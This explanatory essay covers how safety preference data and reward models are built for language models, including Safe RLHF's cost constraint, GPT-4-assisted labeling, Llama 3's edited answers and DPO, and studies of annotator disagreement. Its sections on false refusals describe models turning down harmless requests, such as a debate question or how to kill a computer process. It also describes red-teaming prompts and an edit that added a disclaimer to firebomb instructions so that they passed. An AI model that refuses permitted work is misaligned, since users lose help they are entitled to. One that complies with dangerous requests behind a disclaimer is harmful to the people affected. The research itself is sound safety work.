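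Meta's similar term barely improved its reward model's ranking of pairs, but the effect was larger in the first round of Safe RLHF. A model trained only on harmlessness comparisons ranked 69.5% of pairs correctly and classified 55.4% of answers correctly as safe or unsafe. Adding the safety labels raised these figures to 74.5% and 95.6%.

The developers also tried using a safety classifier's output as the cost, but the resulting model was much less harmless than the one trained with the full cost model. A classifier trained only to separate safe from unsafe answers won't necessarily score a minor violation below a serious one, so training gets less guidance on how to improve an answer that is still unsafe.

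### Training with a limit on harm

The Beaver models did not learn by rejection sampling fine-tuning. Dai and colleagues used constrained reinforcement learning, in which a model maximizes one quantity while keeping another within a limit. Here, PPO raises the average helpfulness reward while trying to keep the average cost below a threshold. To enforce the limit, the developers turn it into a penalty, using a standard technique called the Lagrangian method. The model then maximizes

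average reward − λ · (average cost − threshold)

where λ is a positive weight that changes during training:

new ln λ = ln λ + α · λ · (average cost − threshold)

The constant α sets how quickly λ changes. In the first round, the threshold was 0, λ started at 1 and α was 0.01. If the average cost was 2, one update would raise ln λ by 0.02 and λ to about 1.02. If the cost stayed at 2, λ would double after roughly 25 updates. When the average cost falls below the threshold, λ shrinks and training puts more weight on helpfulness. The developers also divide the combined objective by 1 + λ, so cost has half the weight when λ is 1 and three quarters when λ is 3.

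They compared the changing weight with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. According to GPT-4's judgments, weights of 5 or more and of 0.5 or less improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but did worse than the changing weight. This comparison is more informative than the one with a mixed ranking because it used the same reward and cost models and changed only how they were combined.

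Safe RLHF doesn't need tags to identify risky prompts, as Meta's rule did. However, it limits only the average cost. The developers wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less, but found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning. Nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +9 average zero, so they would meet the first round's limit despite including a very harmful answer. In the second and third rounds, the developers lowered the limit to −3, which leaves more room for error but can still be met when some answers are very harmful.

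According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), a successor called HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing weight with a fixed penalty that applies only when a batch's average cost exceeds the threshold.

Each round of Safe RLHF started from the previous round's model and penalized the new model for drifting too far from it. Wolf and colleagues' simulation suggests that this is riskier than restarting from the original model. To limit overoptimization, the developers saved versions of the model at different stages of training and chose one that had learned enough without starting to exploit the scores. They based this choice on human judgments on a small test set and on scores from "unified" reward and cost models, which were trained on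 data from all three rounds. Other researchers still use these unified models, for example as the training signals in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

### What changed over three rounds

Before the second and third rounds, the researchers attacked the latest model themselves and added the attack prompts that had worked. They also changed the mix of older prompts as the model learned to handle them.

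| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 5,318 | 4,893 | 5,550 |
| Safety prompts not yet solved | 3,491 | 1,500 | 942 |
| New red-teaming prompts | 0 | 464 | 636 |
| Preference pairs | 31,335 | 30,523 | 33,300 |
| Both answers safe | 41% | 62% | 83% |
| One safe, one unsafe | 15% | 18% | 11% |
| Both answers unsafe | 44% | 21% | 6% |
| Cost model's ranking accuracy | 74.5% | 76.1% | 74.2% |
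| Cost model's accuracy on safety labels | 95.6% | 84.5% | 85.9% |

The cost model's ranking accuracy stayed about the same, but its accuracy on safety labels dropped by 11 points after the first round. As Beaver improved, its remaining failures were probably less obvious. One common failure was a refusal that contained harmful content. When asked about the ideal murder weapon, Beaver-v1 declined to answer, compared knives with guns, and then declined again.

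Only about 11% of the answers in the third round's pairs were unsafe. If the test data had the same mix, a model that called every answer safe would miss every unsafe one but still be right about 89% of the time, which is above the cost model's third-round accuracy of 85.9%. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure when unsafe answers are rare. The share of unsafe answers caught and the share of safe answers wrongly flagged would be more useful, but Dai and colleagues report neither.

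The first-round figure of 95.6% looks too high. If annotators are right about 90% of the time, as their 81.68% agreement suggests, even a perfect model would match only about 90% of their labels. The first round's labels may have been cleaner than those in the larger dataset. Or some answers may have appeared in both the training and test data. The developers combined each prompt's three to six answers into pairs, and they don't say how they split the data. If they split it by pair, the same answer could end up in both sets.

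On a separate set of evaluation prompts, annotators labeled 53.08% of Alpaca's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of those from the final model, Beaver-v3. Human judges also compared the models directly, and their preferences put Beaver-v3 ahead by 238 points for harmlessness and 364 for helpfulness on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess. On the usual scale, these differences correspond to winning about 80% and 89% of comparisons. GPT-4's judgments gave gains of 268 points for harmlessness and 245 for helpfulness.

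A drop this large is unlikely to come from labeling errors alone. But the project's own annotators gave the labels, so 2.45% is the rate at which Beaver-v3 broke these guidelines on this set of prompts. A tenth of the red-teaming prompts also went into the evaluation set, so some of the test attacks resembled those used in training. Safety also depends on the sampling temperature. Ji and colleagues found that at a temperature of 1.0, their first Safe RLHF model could still give unsafe answers, such as advising a mafia boss to keep control through intimidation and threats. It was significantly safer at 0.001.

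Dai and colleagues don't report a false refusal rate, and one of their examples suggests this could matter. When asked for the advantages of restricting access to education, Beaver-v2 answered that it could reduce overcrowding and maintain standards, which the researchers counted as a successful attack. Beaver-v3 refused. A student preparing for a debate could reasonably ask the same question, but the refusal would count as correct in the audit because the researchers consider it correct.

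### PKU-SafeRLHF: severity levels and help from GPT-4

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's next dataset, which has safety labels for 265,000 question-and-answer pairs and 166,800 preference pairs. Language models wrote more than three quarters of the prompts, using examples and safety guidelines that people supplied. The answers came from three models in the Llama family, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

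The dataset has 19 categories of harm instead of 14, and each unsafe answer also gets one of three severity levels. Minor harm can be fixed with simple personal measures. Moderate harm requires government or professional help, and severe harm affects whole groups and requires a national or international response. Annotators rated 13.5% of unsafe answers as minor, 72.5% as moderate and 14% as severe.

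The severity labels, which Anthropic's red-teaming data lacked, mostly measure the scale of an event. The moderate level includes harm that kills an individual, so helping to murder one person could get the same label as a medium-sized investment fraud. Almost three quarters of unsafe answers fall in one level, so the labels also miss large differences between answers. The researchers used severity to train a moderation model that filters unsafe conversations, while the cost model still used only the safe and unsafe labels. The moderation model found 94% of unsafe answers but identified only 64% of the severe ones as severe.

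They also collected single and separate rankings for the same answers and used them to train three models. The models' win rates over their starting versions were higher with separate rankings and Safe RLHF than with single rankings and ordinary RLHF, by 3 to 6 percentage points for helpfulness and by 0.4, 5.4 and 5.7 points for harmlessness. These differences are much smaller than in the BeaverTails experiment. Better guidelines for the single ranking may have removed part of its disadvantage. As in the BeaverTails experiment, the training method changed along with the labels.

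The biggest change was in who labeled and checked the answers. GPT-4 labeled each answer first and explained its reasoning, and one of 28 annotators then made a decision with GPT-4's analysis on the screen. The researchers introduced this because human labels had remained inconsistent even after extensive training. Later in the project, the human quality team couldn't keep up, so GPT-4 also became the first auditor. A batch now had to pass three checks:

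| Auditor | Share of batch checked | Agreement needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20% | 80% |
| Quality team | 10% | 85% |
| Researchers | 5–10% | 85% |

The researchers' threshold had been 90% for BeaverTails. With 100 items checked, a batch with a true agreement rate of 85% had about a 57% chance of passing their check under the new threshold, up from 10% under the old one. If the quality team checked another 100 items by the same standard, the chance of passing both checks would be about 32%, so the extra check only partly makes up for the lower threshold.

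GPT-4 agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the annotators did (86.2% versus 83.8%), so it was a reasonable choice for a first check. However, it had helped to produce the labels it was checking. If GPT-4 wrongly called an answer safe and the annotator accepted its reasoning, it would probably approve the label in the audit too. Only the two human checks could then catch the error, and they covered at most a fifth of the batch. Annotators did not simply copy GPT-4's suggestions, since they agreed with it only 82.3% of the time. A blind test, in which some annotators labeled the same answers without seeing GPT-4's analysis, would show how much the suggestions influenced them.

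## Llama 3: annotators who edit the answer they prefer

The Beaver project's annotators could only rank the answers they were given, even when every one was unsafe. For Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, annotators could also improve the answer they preferred. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes two ways to do this, either editing the text directly or telling the model what is wrong and having it revise its own answer. Meta's reviewers had already edited some written examples for Llama 2-Chat, but for Llama 3 the edited text became part of the comparison.

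Much of the process stayed the same. Over six rounds, two different models answered each prompt, and annotators rated how strongly they preferred one answer on a similar four-level scale. They edited answers to only some of the prompts. Meta doesn't report how many prompts this involved or how many of the edits dealt with safety.

### How one edit produces three pairs

Suppose an annotator poses as an angry neighbor and asks what to put in a dog's food to stop the dog barking at night. One model suggests crushed sleeping pills and the other rat poison. Both answers are unsafe, but the annotator prefers the first because the dog might survive. The annotator then replaces the suggestion of pills with a warning that drugging the dog could kill it, and adds advice to keep a record of the noise, talk to the owner, and complain to the local council if that fails.

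The order is now edited, chosen, rejected, which breaks down into three pairs. If the reward model currently scores the edited answer 0.3, the pills 0.5 and the poison −1.0, the usual ranking loss gives these figures:

| Pair | What the reward model can learn from it | Loss | Size of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills over poison | Which of two harmful answers is worse | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Edited over poison | A safe answer beats a very harmful one | 0.24 | 0.21 |
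| Edited over pills | Replacing the harmful advice improves the answer | 0.80 | 0.55 |

Without the edit, only the first pair would exist, and training would raise the score of the answer that recommends pills. With the edit, the downward correction of 0.55 from the third pair outweighs the upward one of 0.18, so that answer's score falls, while the reward model still learns that poison is worse.

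To save computation, Meta put the prompt and its two or three answers into a single training sequence instead of scoring each answer separately, and found that this did not reduce accuracy. The developers shuffled the answers so that the reward model could not learn that the best answer always comes first.

### Which comparisons trained which model

Meta kept only the pairs that annotators graded "better" or "significantly better" and discarded the closer ones. This probably removed many choices that were nearly guesses, judging by the Llama 2-Chat reward model's poor accuracy on close pairs.

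Dropping pairs that were too close may also discard some of the most useful edits. An edit helps most when neither answer is acceptable, but annotators would probably record only a weak preference between two equally dangerous answers. Meta doesn't say whether an edited answer stayed in the data when its original pair was dropped.

The reward model was trained on all the comparisons collected so far, the approach that had worked better in Wolf and colleagues' simulation. Llama 2-Chat had separate reward models for safety and helpfulness, but Llama 3 had one that covered different capabilities. Some later developers have returned to a separate reward model for safety. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes one built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and trained on pairs that expert annotators had judged for safety violations.

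For rejection sampling, the developers drew 10 to 30 answers per prompt, usually from the best model of the previous round. In later rounds, they added instructions about tone and format before sampling. They then fine-tuned the pretrained model on the selected answers, together with synthetic data and a small amount of human-written material.

The developers also filtered this data for quality, using scores from the reward model and ratings from a Llama 3 model. The two often disagreed, and the developers kept examples that either one rated highly, because this found the most good examples in an internal test. For safety, a stricter rule might be better. If the reward model overrates answers that lecture the user, as Llama 2-Chat's apparently did, those answers can pass this filter even when the Llama 3 model rates them low.

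### Direct preference optimization

Each round ended with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chat model itself on preference pairs. It uses the same ranking loss as a reward model, but computes each answer's score from the chat model's own probabilities:

score = β · ln(probability under the model in training / probability under the starting model)

An answer's score rises when training makes the answer more likely. The constant β, which Meta set to 0.1, controls how much a change in probability affects the score. Meta also tried PPO but found that DPO needed less computing power for large models and performed better, especially at following precise instructions.

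For DPO, the developers mainly used the most recent comparisons, gathered with the best models from earlier rounds, so that the data resembled what the model being trained would write. An old comparison between two clumsy answers can still help a reward model detect clumsiness, but it is less useful for DPO if the current model would never write either answer.

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, so it can fall even when the model becomes less likely to give the chosen answer. This weakness matters for edited answers. Before training, both scores are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the chosen answer half as likely and the rejected one a hundred times less likely, the difference becomes 0.1 × (ln 100 − ln 2) = 0.39 and the loss falls to 0.52.

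As a precaution, Meta added the ordinary next-word prediction loss on the chosen answer, with a weight of 0.2, which rewards the model for keeping that answer likely. It also left special formatting markers out of the DPO loss. These markers appear in both the chosen and the rejected answer, so including them would push their probability up and down at the same time, which could make the model repeat itself or stop abruptly.

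### Cleaner safety data and a new tone

The developers measured safety by the share of answers that broke Meta's policy (the violation rate) and by the false refusal rate. After extensive experiments, they concluded that the quality of safety data matters more than the quantity.

Most of this data came from outside vendors' annotators, and it contained errors and inconsistencies, particularly where the guidelines were nuanced. Meta built AI-assisted annotation tools to support its quality checks. It does not publish error rates with and without them, so outsiders can't judge how much the tools helped.

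To reduce false refusals, Meta collected borderline prompts closely related to the adversarial ones. One asked how to "steal the spotlight" from a friend who always acts like the main character. Annotators wrote careful answers to the safety prompts, and Meta used a higher share of borderline examples in the harder risk areas. A model that has seen both kinds of prompt in the same area has to learn what separates them instead of refusing whenever the word "steal" appears.

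The 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data in its training mix than the 70-billion-parameter model to reach similar safety, and it was worse at telling adversarial prompts from borderline ones. Safety training in English carried over poorly to other languages, so Meta collected separate data for each language.

Meta also wrote a guideline for the tone of refusals and required all new safety data to follow it. The developers revised older safety answers to match, using automatic rewriting and editing with people involved, and trained a classifier to assess the tone. They report a significant improvement in the model's wording. In the general training data, they also limited overused phrases such as "I'm sorry".

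Rewriting an old answer's tone addresses the lecturing style that users disliked in Llama 2-Chat, but it keeps the original decision to refuse or comply, so a refusal to explain how to kill a computer process is still a false refusal after it is made polite. If the guidelines have changed since the answer was written, someone has to check that decision separately.

### Results on Meta's private tests

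Meta compared the 405-billion-parameter model with two commercial systems and one open model on internal benchmarks, which had more than 4,000 prompts for each language or capability. Meta also tested Llama 3 together with Llama Guard, a separate model that screens prompts and answers.

With Llama Guard, Llama 3 was at least as safe as both commercial systems in every language Meta supported, and its false refusal rate was competitive. Without Llama Guard, it broke the policy much less often than the open model but refused more harmless prompts. In tests with long documents, Llama 3 had fewer violations and fewer false refusals than one commercial system. It was safer than the other but refused more often, both in these tests and when the models could use a search tool.

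These benchmarks are internal, and Meta hid the competitors' names because outsiders could not reproduce the figures. Meta also wrote the policy that defined a violation, so a competitor would count as less safe wherever its own policy differs from Meta's, for example on medical advice.

The results also can't show whether editing helped, because Meta changed the base model, prompts, quality checks and training method at the same time and reports no comparison between training with and without the edited answers. Evidence on editing has to come from other experiments, most of which weren't about safety.

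### Showing which words mattered

An ordinary comparison between two long answers doesn't show what the annotator disliked about the rejected one, but an edit does because it leaves most of the text unchanged. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (*Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, 2024) used edits to train a reward model that scores each token, a word or part of a word, instead of the whole answer.

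They took the rejected answer from each pair in a public dataset and had it edited as lightly as possible. An answer's total reward is the average of its tokens' rewards. If the edited and original answers both have T tokens, and the unchanged tokens keep the same rewards, those tokens cancel out and only the edited ones matter:

loss ≈ −log σ((rewards of the new tokens − rewards of the replaced tokens) / T)

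During PPO, the language model gets a reward for each token it writes, so it can learn which part of an answer went wrong.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and compared its answers with those of an older OpenAI model. With ordinary PPO on the original comparisons, it won 46.5% of the time. Training on edits raised this to 51.2%, and adding token-level rewards raised it to 51.6%, each with a margin of error of about 1.8 points. PPO also reached its best performance in two hours instead of four. Nearly all of the quality improvement came from the edits, since the extra 0.4 points from token-level rewards is well within the margin of error.

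Anthropic's Claude-2 made these edits rather than people, and a Claude model also judged the results, so some of the gain may reflect a bias toward Claude's own style. The reward model's accuracy rose from 58.2% to 85.2%, but if the test pairs also contained Claude's edits, it could have scored well just by recognizing that style.

The assumption about unchanged words is also doubtful for safety. "Mix it in well so the dog doesn't notice" is harmful advice after a sentence about sleeping pills but harmless after one about medicine from a vet. A token-level reward model would have to learn such differences from the context, while the simplified loss assumes they don't exist.

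### Human feedback with revisions by the model

An experiment with human annotators comes closer to Meta's second option, in which the model revises its own answer. For *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had people highlight the passages they liked and disliked in long answers and give reasons. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that had written the answers then revised the disliked passages one at a time, producing 277 chains of revisions with 1,303 steps in total.

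The researchers trained the same model on different kinds of pairs, and human judges compared the results. The scores below use the Elo scale.

| Training data | Elo score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 1383 |
| Fine-tuning on the final revisions | 1377 |
| Ordinary comparisons of two answers | 1465 |
| First revision over the original | 1525 |
| Final revision over the original | 1612 |
| Each revision over the one before | 1634 |

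The best method beat ordinary comparisons by 169 points, which corresponds to winning about 73% of the time. Using every step instead of just the first and last versions made no statistically significant difference. Imitating the revised answers did not help, so the benefit came from contrasting them with the originals.

Highlighting passages added only 36 seconds per pair of answers (455 seconds, compared with 419 for a plain comparison), probably because careful reading takes most of the time in either case. But the judges made only 263 comparisons, so the scores are imprecise, and the tasks involved reviews, news, encyclopedia articles and research papers.

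Edits by skilled people also seem to carry a useful signal. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) describes reward models trained on expert writers' edits to AI text. When professionals judged new answers in fiction, nonfiction and marketing, their judgments agreed with the reward models. The writers who made the edits were experts in literary quality, but a safety annotator may have no special knowledge of drugs, fraud or self-harm.

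### Edits that leave the harm in place

An editor can also satisfy a reader without making the answer safer. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* describes a test in which GPT-4o received a simplified model of an annotator's rules and changed unsafe answers as little as possible to make them pass. In the published examples, GPT-4o was also the annotator.

Some of GPT-4o's edits removed the danger. It changed instructions for mailing a bomb into instructions for mailing a gift, which is an absurd reply to someone who asked about a bomb. In another case, it left the instructions for making a firebomb untouched and added a note that the description was fictional, and the label changed from unsafe to safe.

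If the firebomb example were used as a preference pair, it would teach a reward model that a disclaimer makes dangerous instructions acceptable. The chat model could then learn to add a warning and comply anyway, as early versions of Llama 2-Chat did. The researchers don't report how often this happened. A human editor who knows the guidelines might do better, but one short of time has a reason to make the smallest change that will pass.

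Edits that fix only some of an answer's problems suit some kinds of training better than others. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) simulated users with a language model that had a hidden list of style preferences. Thorough users edited answers to meet the whole list, while partial users applied only part of it each time. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on these edits and measured how much a thorough user would still have to change in its answers. The table shows the results for summaries, with lower numbers being better.

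| Training method | Data from thorough users | Data from partial users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Imitating the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| DPO, edited over original | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Both combined | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Imitation barely helped when the edits were partial, because the model also copied the faults users had left in. DPO did better on such data because it only requires the edit to be better than the original. Combining the two, which resembles Meta's DPO with the added next-word loss, worked best for summaries. The combination was less reliable for emails, where it hardly improved on the untrained model when edits were partial, and DPO alone did much better.

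Suppose a safety annotator deletes the quantities from a recipe for a dangerous drug but leaves the ingredients. The edited answer should rank above the original, but the model shouldn't learn to write it. Meta's three-way ranking records only that the edited answer is better, while a separate safety label on it would show that it is still unsafe.

### Assuming that the edit is an improvement

Meta ranks the edited answer first without requiring anyone to compare it with the original. This assumes that the edit improved the answer, as Bai and colleagues had assumed about edits to answers from Anthropic's assistant. The assumption is usually reasonable, since annotators edit answers to improve them, but an edit can fail to do so.

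*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports many such failures in a large NVIDIA project. Some annotators wrote feedback on an answer, and others edited the answer to follow that feedback. Early on, editors often ignored the feedback and made the changes they thought were needed. The developers had these tasks redone and kept 3,274 cases with both a bad edit and a good one. Bad edits shortened the answer by 122 characters on average, while good ones lengthened it by 33. Wang and colleagues suggest that editors were tempted to delete text because deleting is easier than writing.

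In safety work, deleting content could easily look like caution. An editor who cuts an answer about medication down to "ask your doctor" removes any risky detail, but also the warning signs the user needed to know. The three-way ranking would record the edit as an improvement, and the reward model would learn to score shorter, vaguer answers higher.

The project also suggests that some answers are too poor to fix by editing. Wang and colleagues excluded answers that most annotators had rated as not helpful, because these needed a complete rewrite. When both of the model's answers are dangerous, a safety editor may also have to write a new answer, which loses the advantage of a small, informative change. The project excluded potentially unsafe prompts, so it provides no direct evidence about how well people edit dangerous answers.

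CH-Wang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about revisions made in steps. A half-revised answer may be inconsistent in style or purpose, and so worse than the original, even if the final version is better. A developer could test the assumption that edits improve answers by showing a second annotator both versions in random order, without revealing which is the edit. This would require one extra comparison per edit tested, and a sample of edits would be enough to estimate how often they fail.

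### Text that the model would not have written

A directly edited answer is partly written by a human, so a reward model may learn to recognize human writing instead of the improvement. Rejection sampling would then favor the model's answers that resemble an annotator's writing. Misra and colleagues point out that taking only one of the two answers from the model affects the theory and practical results of learning from edits.

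*AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in conversation, compared models' preferences for their own drafts and for versions that people had edited. Claude Opus 4.6 slightly preferred the edited versions, but all the other models preferred their own drafts. The edits may have been unfamiliar to the models, or the models may be poor at judging responses. Either way, a developer who asks a model to check annotators' edits to its own drafts can expect some bias against the edits.

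Having the model revise the answer avoids much of this problem, because the wording remains its own. Other developers use no human editing. For harmful prompts, *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports taking both the safe and the unsafe answers from a pool of five open models. Some of the unsafe answers come from known jailbreak techniques, and an automatic classifier sorts the results. This keeps annotators' style out of the pairs, but it also means that nobody improves the best available answer.

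### When two answers are too alike

A light edit makes it easier for a reward model to learn from what changed, but the similarity between the two answers can cause problems in DPO. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) showed that these problems can be serious. The study sampled two answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of a set of unsafe prompts and preferred refusals to other answers. If both answers were refusals or neither was, a reward model picked the better one. Both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts.

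They then trained the model with DPO on these pairs. The training was meant only to make the model refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. A smaller Google model's rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. DPO had made both refusals in a pair less likely and shifted some of their probability to harmful answers. The researchers saw the same effect with single words, where training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could make "Yes" more likely.

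To find the pairs responsible, they compared the model's internal representations of the two answers. Each word has a vector, a list of numbers, that represents the text up to that point. If H⁺ is the sum of these vectors for the preferred answer and H⁻ the sum for the other, the similarity score is

H⁺ · H⁻ − |H⁺|²

Pairs with higher scores did more damage. When the researchers adjusted the score for length and trained only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, the refusal rate rose instead of falling. Adding a next-word loss on the preferred answer, as Meta did, also kept the rate from falling, but raised it less than filtering did.

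Meta's experiments led to a compatible conclusion. Safety training with DPO worked especially well when the embedding vectors of the two answers were nearly orthogonal, meaning that they pointed in unrelated directions. In the formula above, that would make the first term close to zero and the similarity score low.

An edited refusal and its original may be too similar to use as a preference pair. CH-Wang and colleagues found that standard DPO could break down completely on their step-by-step revisions, and they got their best results with a variant designed for similar answers. But in Razin and colleagues' tests on general instructions, the edit distance between two answers did not predict which pairs would cause trouble. Changing "pills" to "chicken" alters one word but most of the meaning, and a model can represent two refusals almost identically even when they share hardly any words.

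The three pairs from one edit may therefore suit different uses. In the barking dog example, the pair that ranks the edited answer above the pills answer is the most informative for the reward model. For DPO, the pair that ranks the edited answer above the poison answer is probably the safer choice, because those two answers have less in common. Meta doesn't specify which of the three pairs it used for DPO.

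## Why annotators disagree about what is safe

A reward model can learn about safety from comparisons or edits only if annotators broadly agree on what "safe" means. In the Peking University project, two annotators gave different safety labels to nearly one answer in five. Carelessness, unclear rules and differing values can all cause such disagreement, and each needs a different remedy.

### Three sources of disagreement

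*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, a 2026 study by researchers at Apple and Harvard, separates these causes and gives each a name.

Operational failures are mistakes in carrying out the task. Suppose a user tells a racist joke and the model politely declines to continue it. The annotator should judge only the model's reply, but labels it unsafe because of the joke. Better annotator training and quality control can fix these mistakes.

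Policy ambiguity means the guidelines allow more than one reading. A rule against "offensive language" doesn't settle whether a model may quote a slur in a history lesson, so two careful annotators can give opposite labels. Somebody has to rewrite the rule, because giving annotators more training on the same wording won't help.

Value pluralism means that annotators hold different views about what is harmful. When a user insists that the Earth is flat, one annotator may want the model to correct the claim, while another sees no harm in the model changing the subject in a friendly way. The developer then has to decide whose views should count, and how.

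The researchers concede that unclear rules and differing values often overlap as causes of disagreement. For example, a developer can make the rule clear by deciding whether a history lesson may include slurs, but the decision will match some annotators' values better than others'.

### Inferring an annotator's rules from their labels

Asking annotators to explain every label is expensive, and people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. The researchers therefore inferred each annotator's rules from the labels alone.

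The researchers first had GPT-4o list the safety-relevant words and phrases in BeaverTails. They then removed near-duplicates and grouped related terms, so that bullets and gunpowder became "ammunition", which left 483 concepts. Software marked which concepts appeared in each item, about ten on average. The researchers then trained a simple model for each annotator to predict that person's labels from the concepts.

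One kind of model gives each concept a weight of zero or more and adds up the weights, so a concept can only make the label "unsafe" more likely. The other kind is a list of rules, such as "weapon and instructions", and predicts "unsafe" if any rule matches. Both kinds treat an item as safe unless something counts against it. A person can read these models and see which rules one annotator has and another lacks.

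To test the method, the researchers had GPT-4o label the data twice, once treating weapons as safe and once treating drugs as safe. The simple models recovered the difference, but real annotators probably differ in subtler ways.

The researchers also compared five AI annotators, two from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Alibaba's Qwen family. The 10–20% disagreement mentioned earlier comes from their labels for the BeaverTails category on drugs and weapons, and it appeared even between models from the same family. These annotators don't get tired or bored, so a likely cause is that the task is vague, since the dataset supplies safe and unsafe labels but no detailed guidelines.

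The rule lists' headline accuracy of over 80% applies to only three of the five AI annotators on BeaverTails. Accuracy across all five ranged from 71% to 83% on BeaverTails and from 74% to 80% on a second dataset, WildGuardMix. The lists found only 47–78% of the unsafe labels on BeaverTails and 48–62% on WildGuardMix. A rule list is therefore a useful outline of how an annotator decides, but it omits many of the annotator's reasons for calling something unsafe.

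### What 123 people made of the same conversations

Most annotation projects collect three to five labels per item, too few to study disagreement closely. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States judge the same 350 conversations. In each one, someone had tried to provoke an unsafe reply from a chatbot. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, formed by combining three age bands with four racial or ethnic categories.

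Raters answered 16 safety questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation, and policy violations such as endorsing a brand. A single "yes" made the overall label unsafe, so endorsing a brand could count the same as inciting hatred. This rule also turns a small error rate on each question into a large one overall. If a rater wrongly answered "yes" to each question 2% of the time, independently, they would label about 28% of harmless replies unsafe (1 − 0.98^16).

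Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. They then compared the majority's labels with those of trust and safety experts, and the two differed on 34% of conversations. The experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe" on 30% of all conversations, and the reverse was true for 4%.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* applies its method to these data, using a new list of concepts that also describes what the chatbot did. The researchers looked for rules in a rater's list that were missing from a list learned from the experts' labels. Some raters had labeled safe replies unsafe because of what the user wrote, which is an operational failure. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject without correcting the user, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful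 topic. The experts considered these replies safe, but the guidelines didn't clearly cover them, so the researchers count these cases as ambiguity.

All three patterns involve raters who were stricter than the experts, because the researchers looked only for rules that the experts lacked. The patterns therefore can't explain the far more common case where the experts called a reply unsafe and most raters accepted it. The researchers also used all 123 raters, including the 19 that Aroyo and colleagues had removed, so some of the unusual rules may come from careless work.

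### Differences between demographic groups

The researchers then trained a rule list for each demographic group on that group's majority labels. The list for millennials included a rule against kind replies that change the subject after a user presents a false claim as true, while the list for people in Generation X or older did not. The rule matched a conversation in which a user said that the Earth was flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot replied by talking about the wonders of nature and asking whether the user had seen Mount Everest. In another case, college-educated raters labeled a reply recommending tea for a cough unsafe, perhaps because it resembled medical advice, while raters with less education accepted it.

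These examples illustrate how groups can differ, but they don't show how much of the disagreement such differences explain. The researchers warn against using them to predict what any individual will think.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) measured the size of the effect by having 100 people in the United States rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. A language model had written versions of each request ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and the researchers chose mostly prompts from the middle of that range. One prompt that divided people asked which tools the academic literature mentions most often in cases of self-harm.

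The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the researchers included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved crime or harm to children, explained 27%. Li and colleagues point out that traits could not have explained much in this design, because most of the variation was between prompts. Still, a developer who knows a rater's age, politics and education can't predict their ratings well.

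An effect can also reverse from one task to another. More educated people gave lower harm ratings in PluriHarms but were stricter about the tea. A balanced panel makes it less likely that a whole group's concerns go unnoticed, but it doesn't capture most of the differences between individuals.

### How consistent each annotator is

Some of the remaining variation may come from individual people answering inconsistently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings don't express a stable preference. They cite survey research in which people answered the same political question months apart and gave almost unrelated answers.

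To test this idea, they used PluriHarms and PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. For PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models and rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100, which participants didn't see. They had no guidelines on what makes an answer good, so the scores measure how much they liked an answer rather than how safe it was.

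Ghafouri and colleagues compared the scores that each annotator gave to pairs of similar prompts, and counted a pair as conflicting if its scores were at least 15 points apart. The typical PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of their pairs, and the typical PluriHarms annotator on 36.7%.

Software measured the similarity of two prompts by turning each into a vector and comparing the vectors' directions, with 1 as a perfect match. Pairs had to reach 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms. However, similar prompts don't always deserve similar scores.

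In PRISM, participants rated answers from up to four models to the same opening prompt. A participant who gave a good answer 85 and a bad one 40 was doing the task properly, but matching only the prompts would count this as a conflict. Of the 43,933 pairs with similar prompts, 54.9% conflicted, close to the typical annotator's rate. Four answers make six pairs, so PRISM's 8,011 conversations could supply up to 48,000 pairs from opening prompts alone, and most of the pool may therefore be pairs of different answers to the same prompt. In a narrower pool of 683 pairs, only 136 (19.9%) conflicted, and only 65 of those conflicts involved identical answers.

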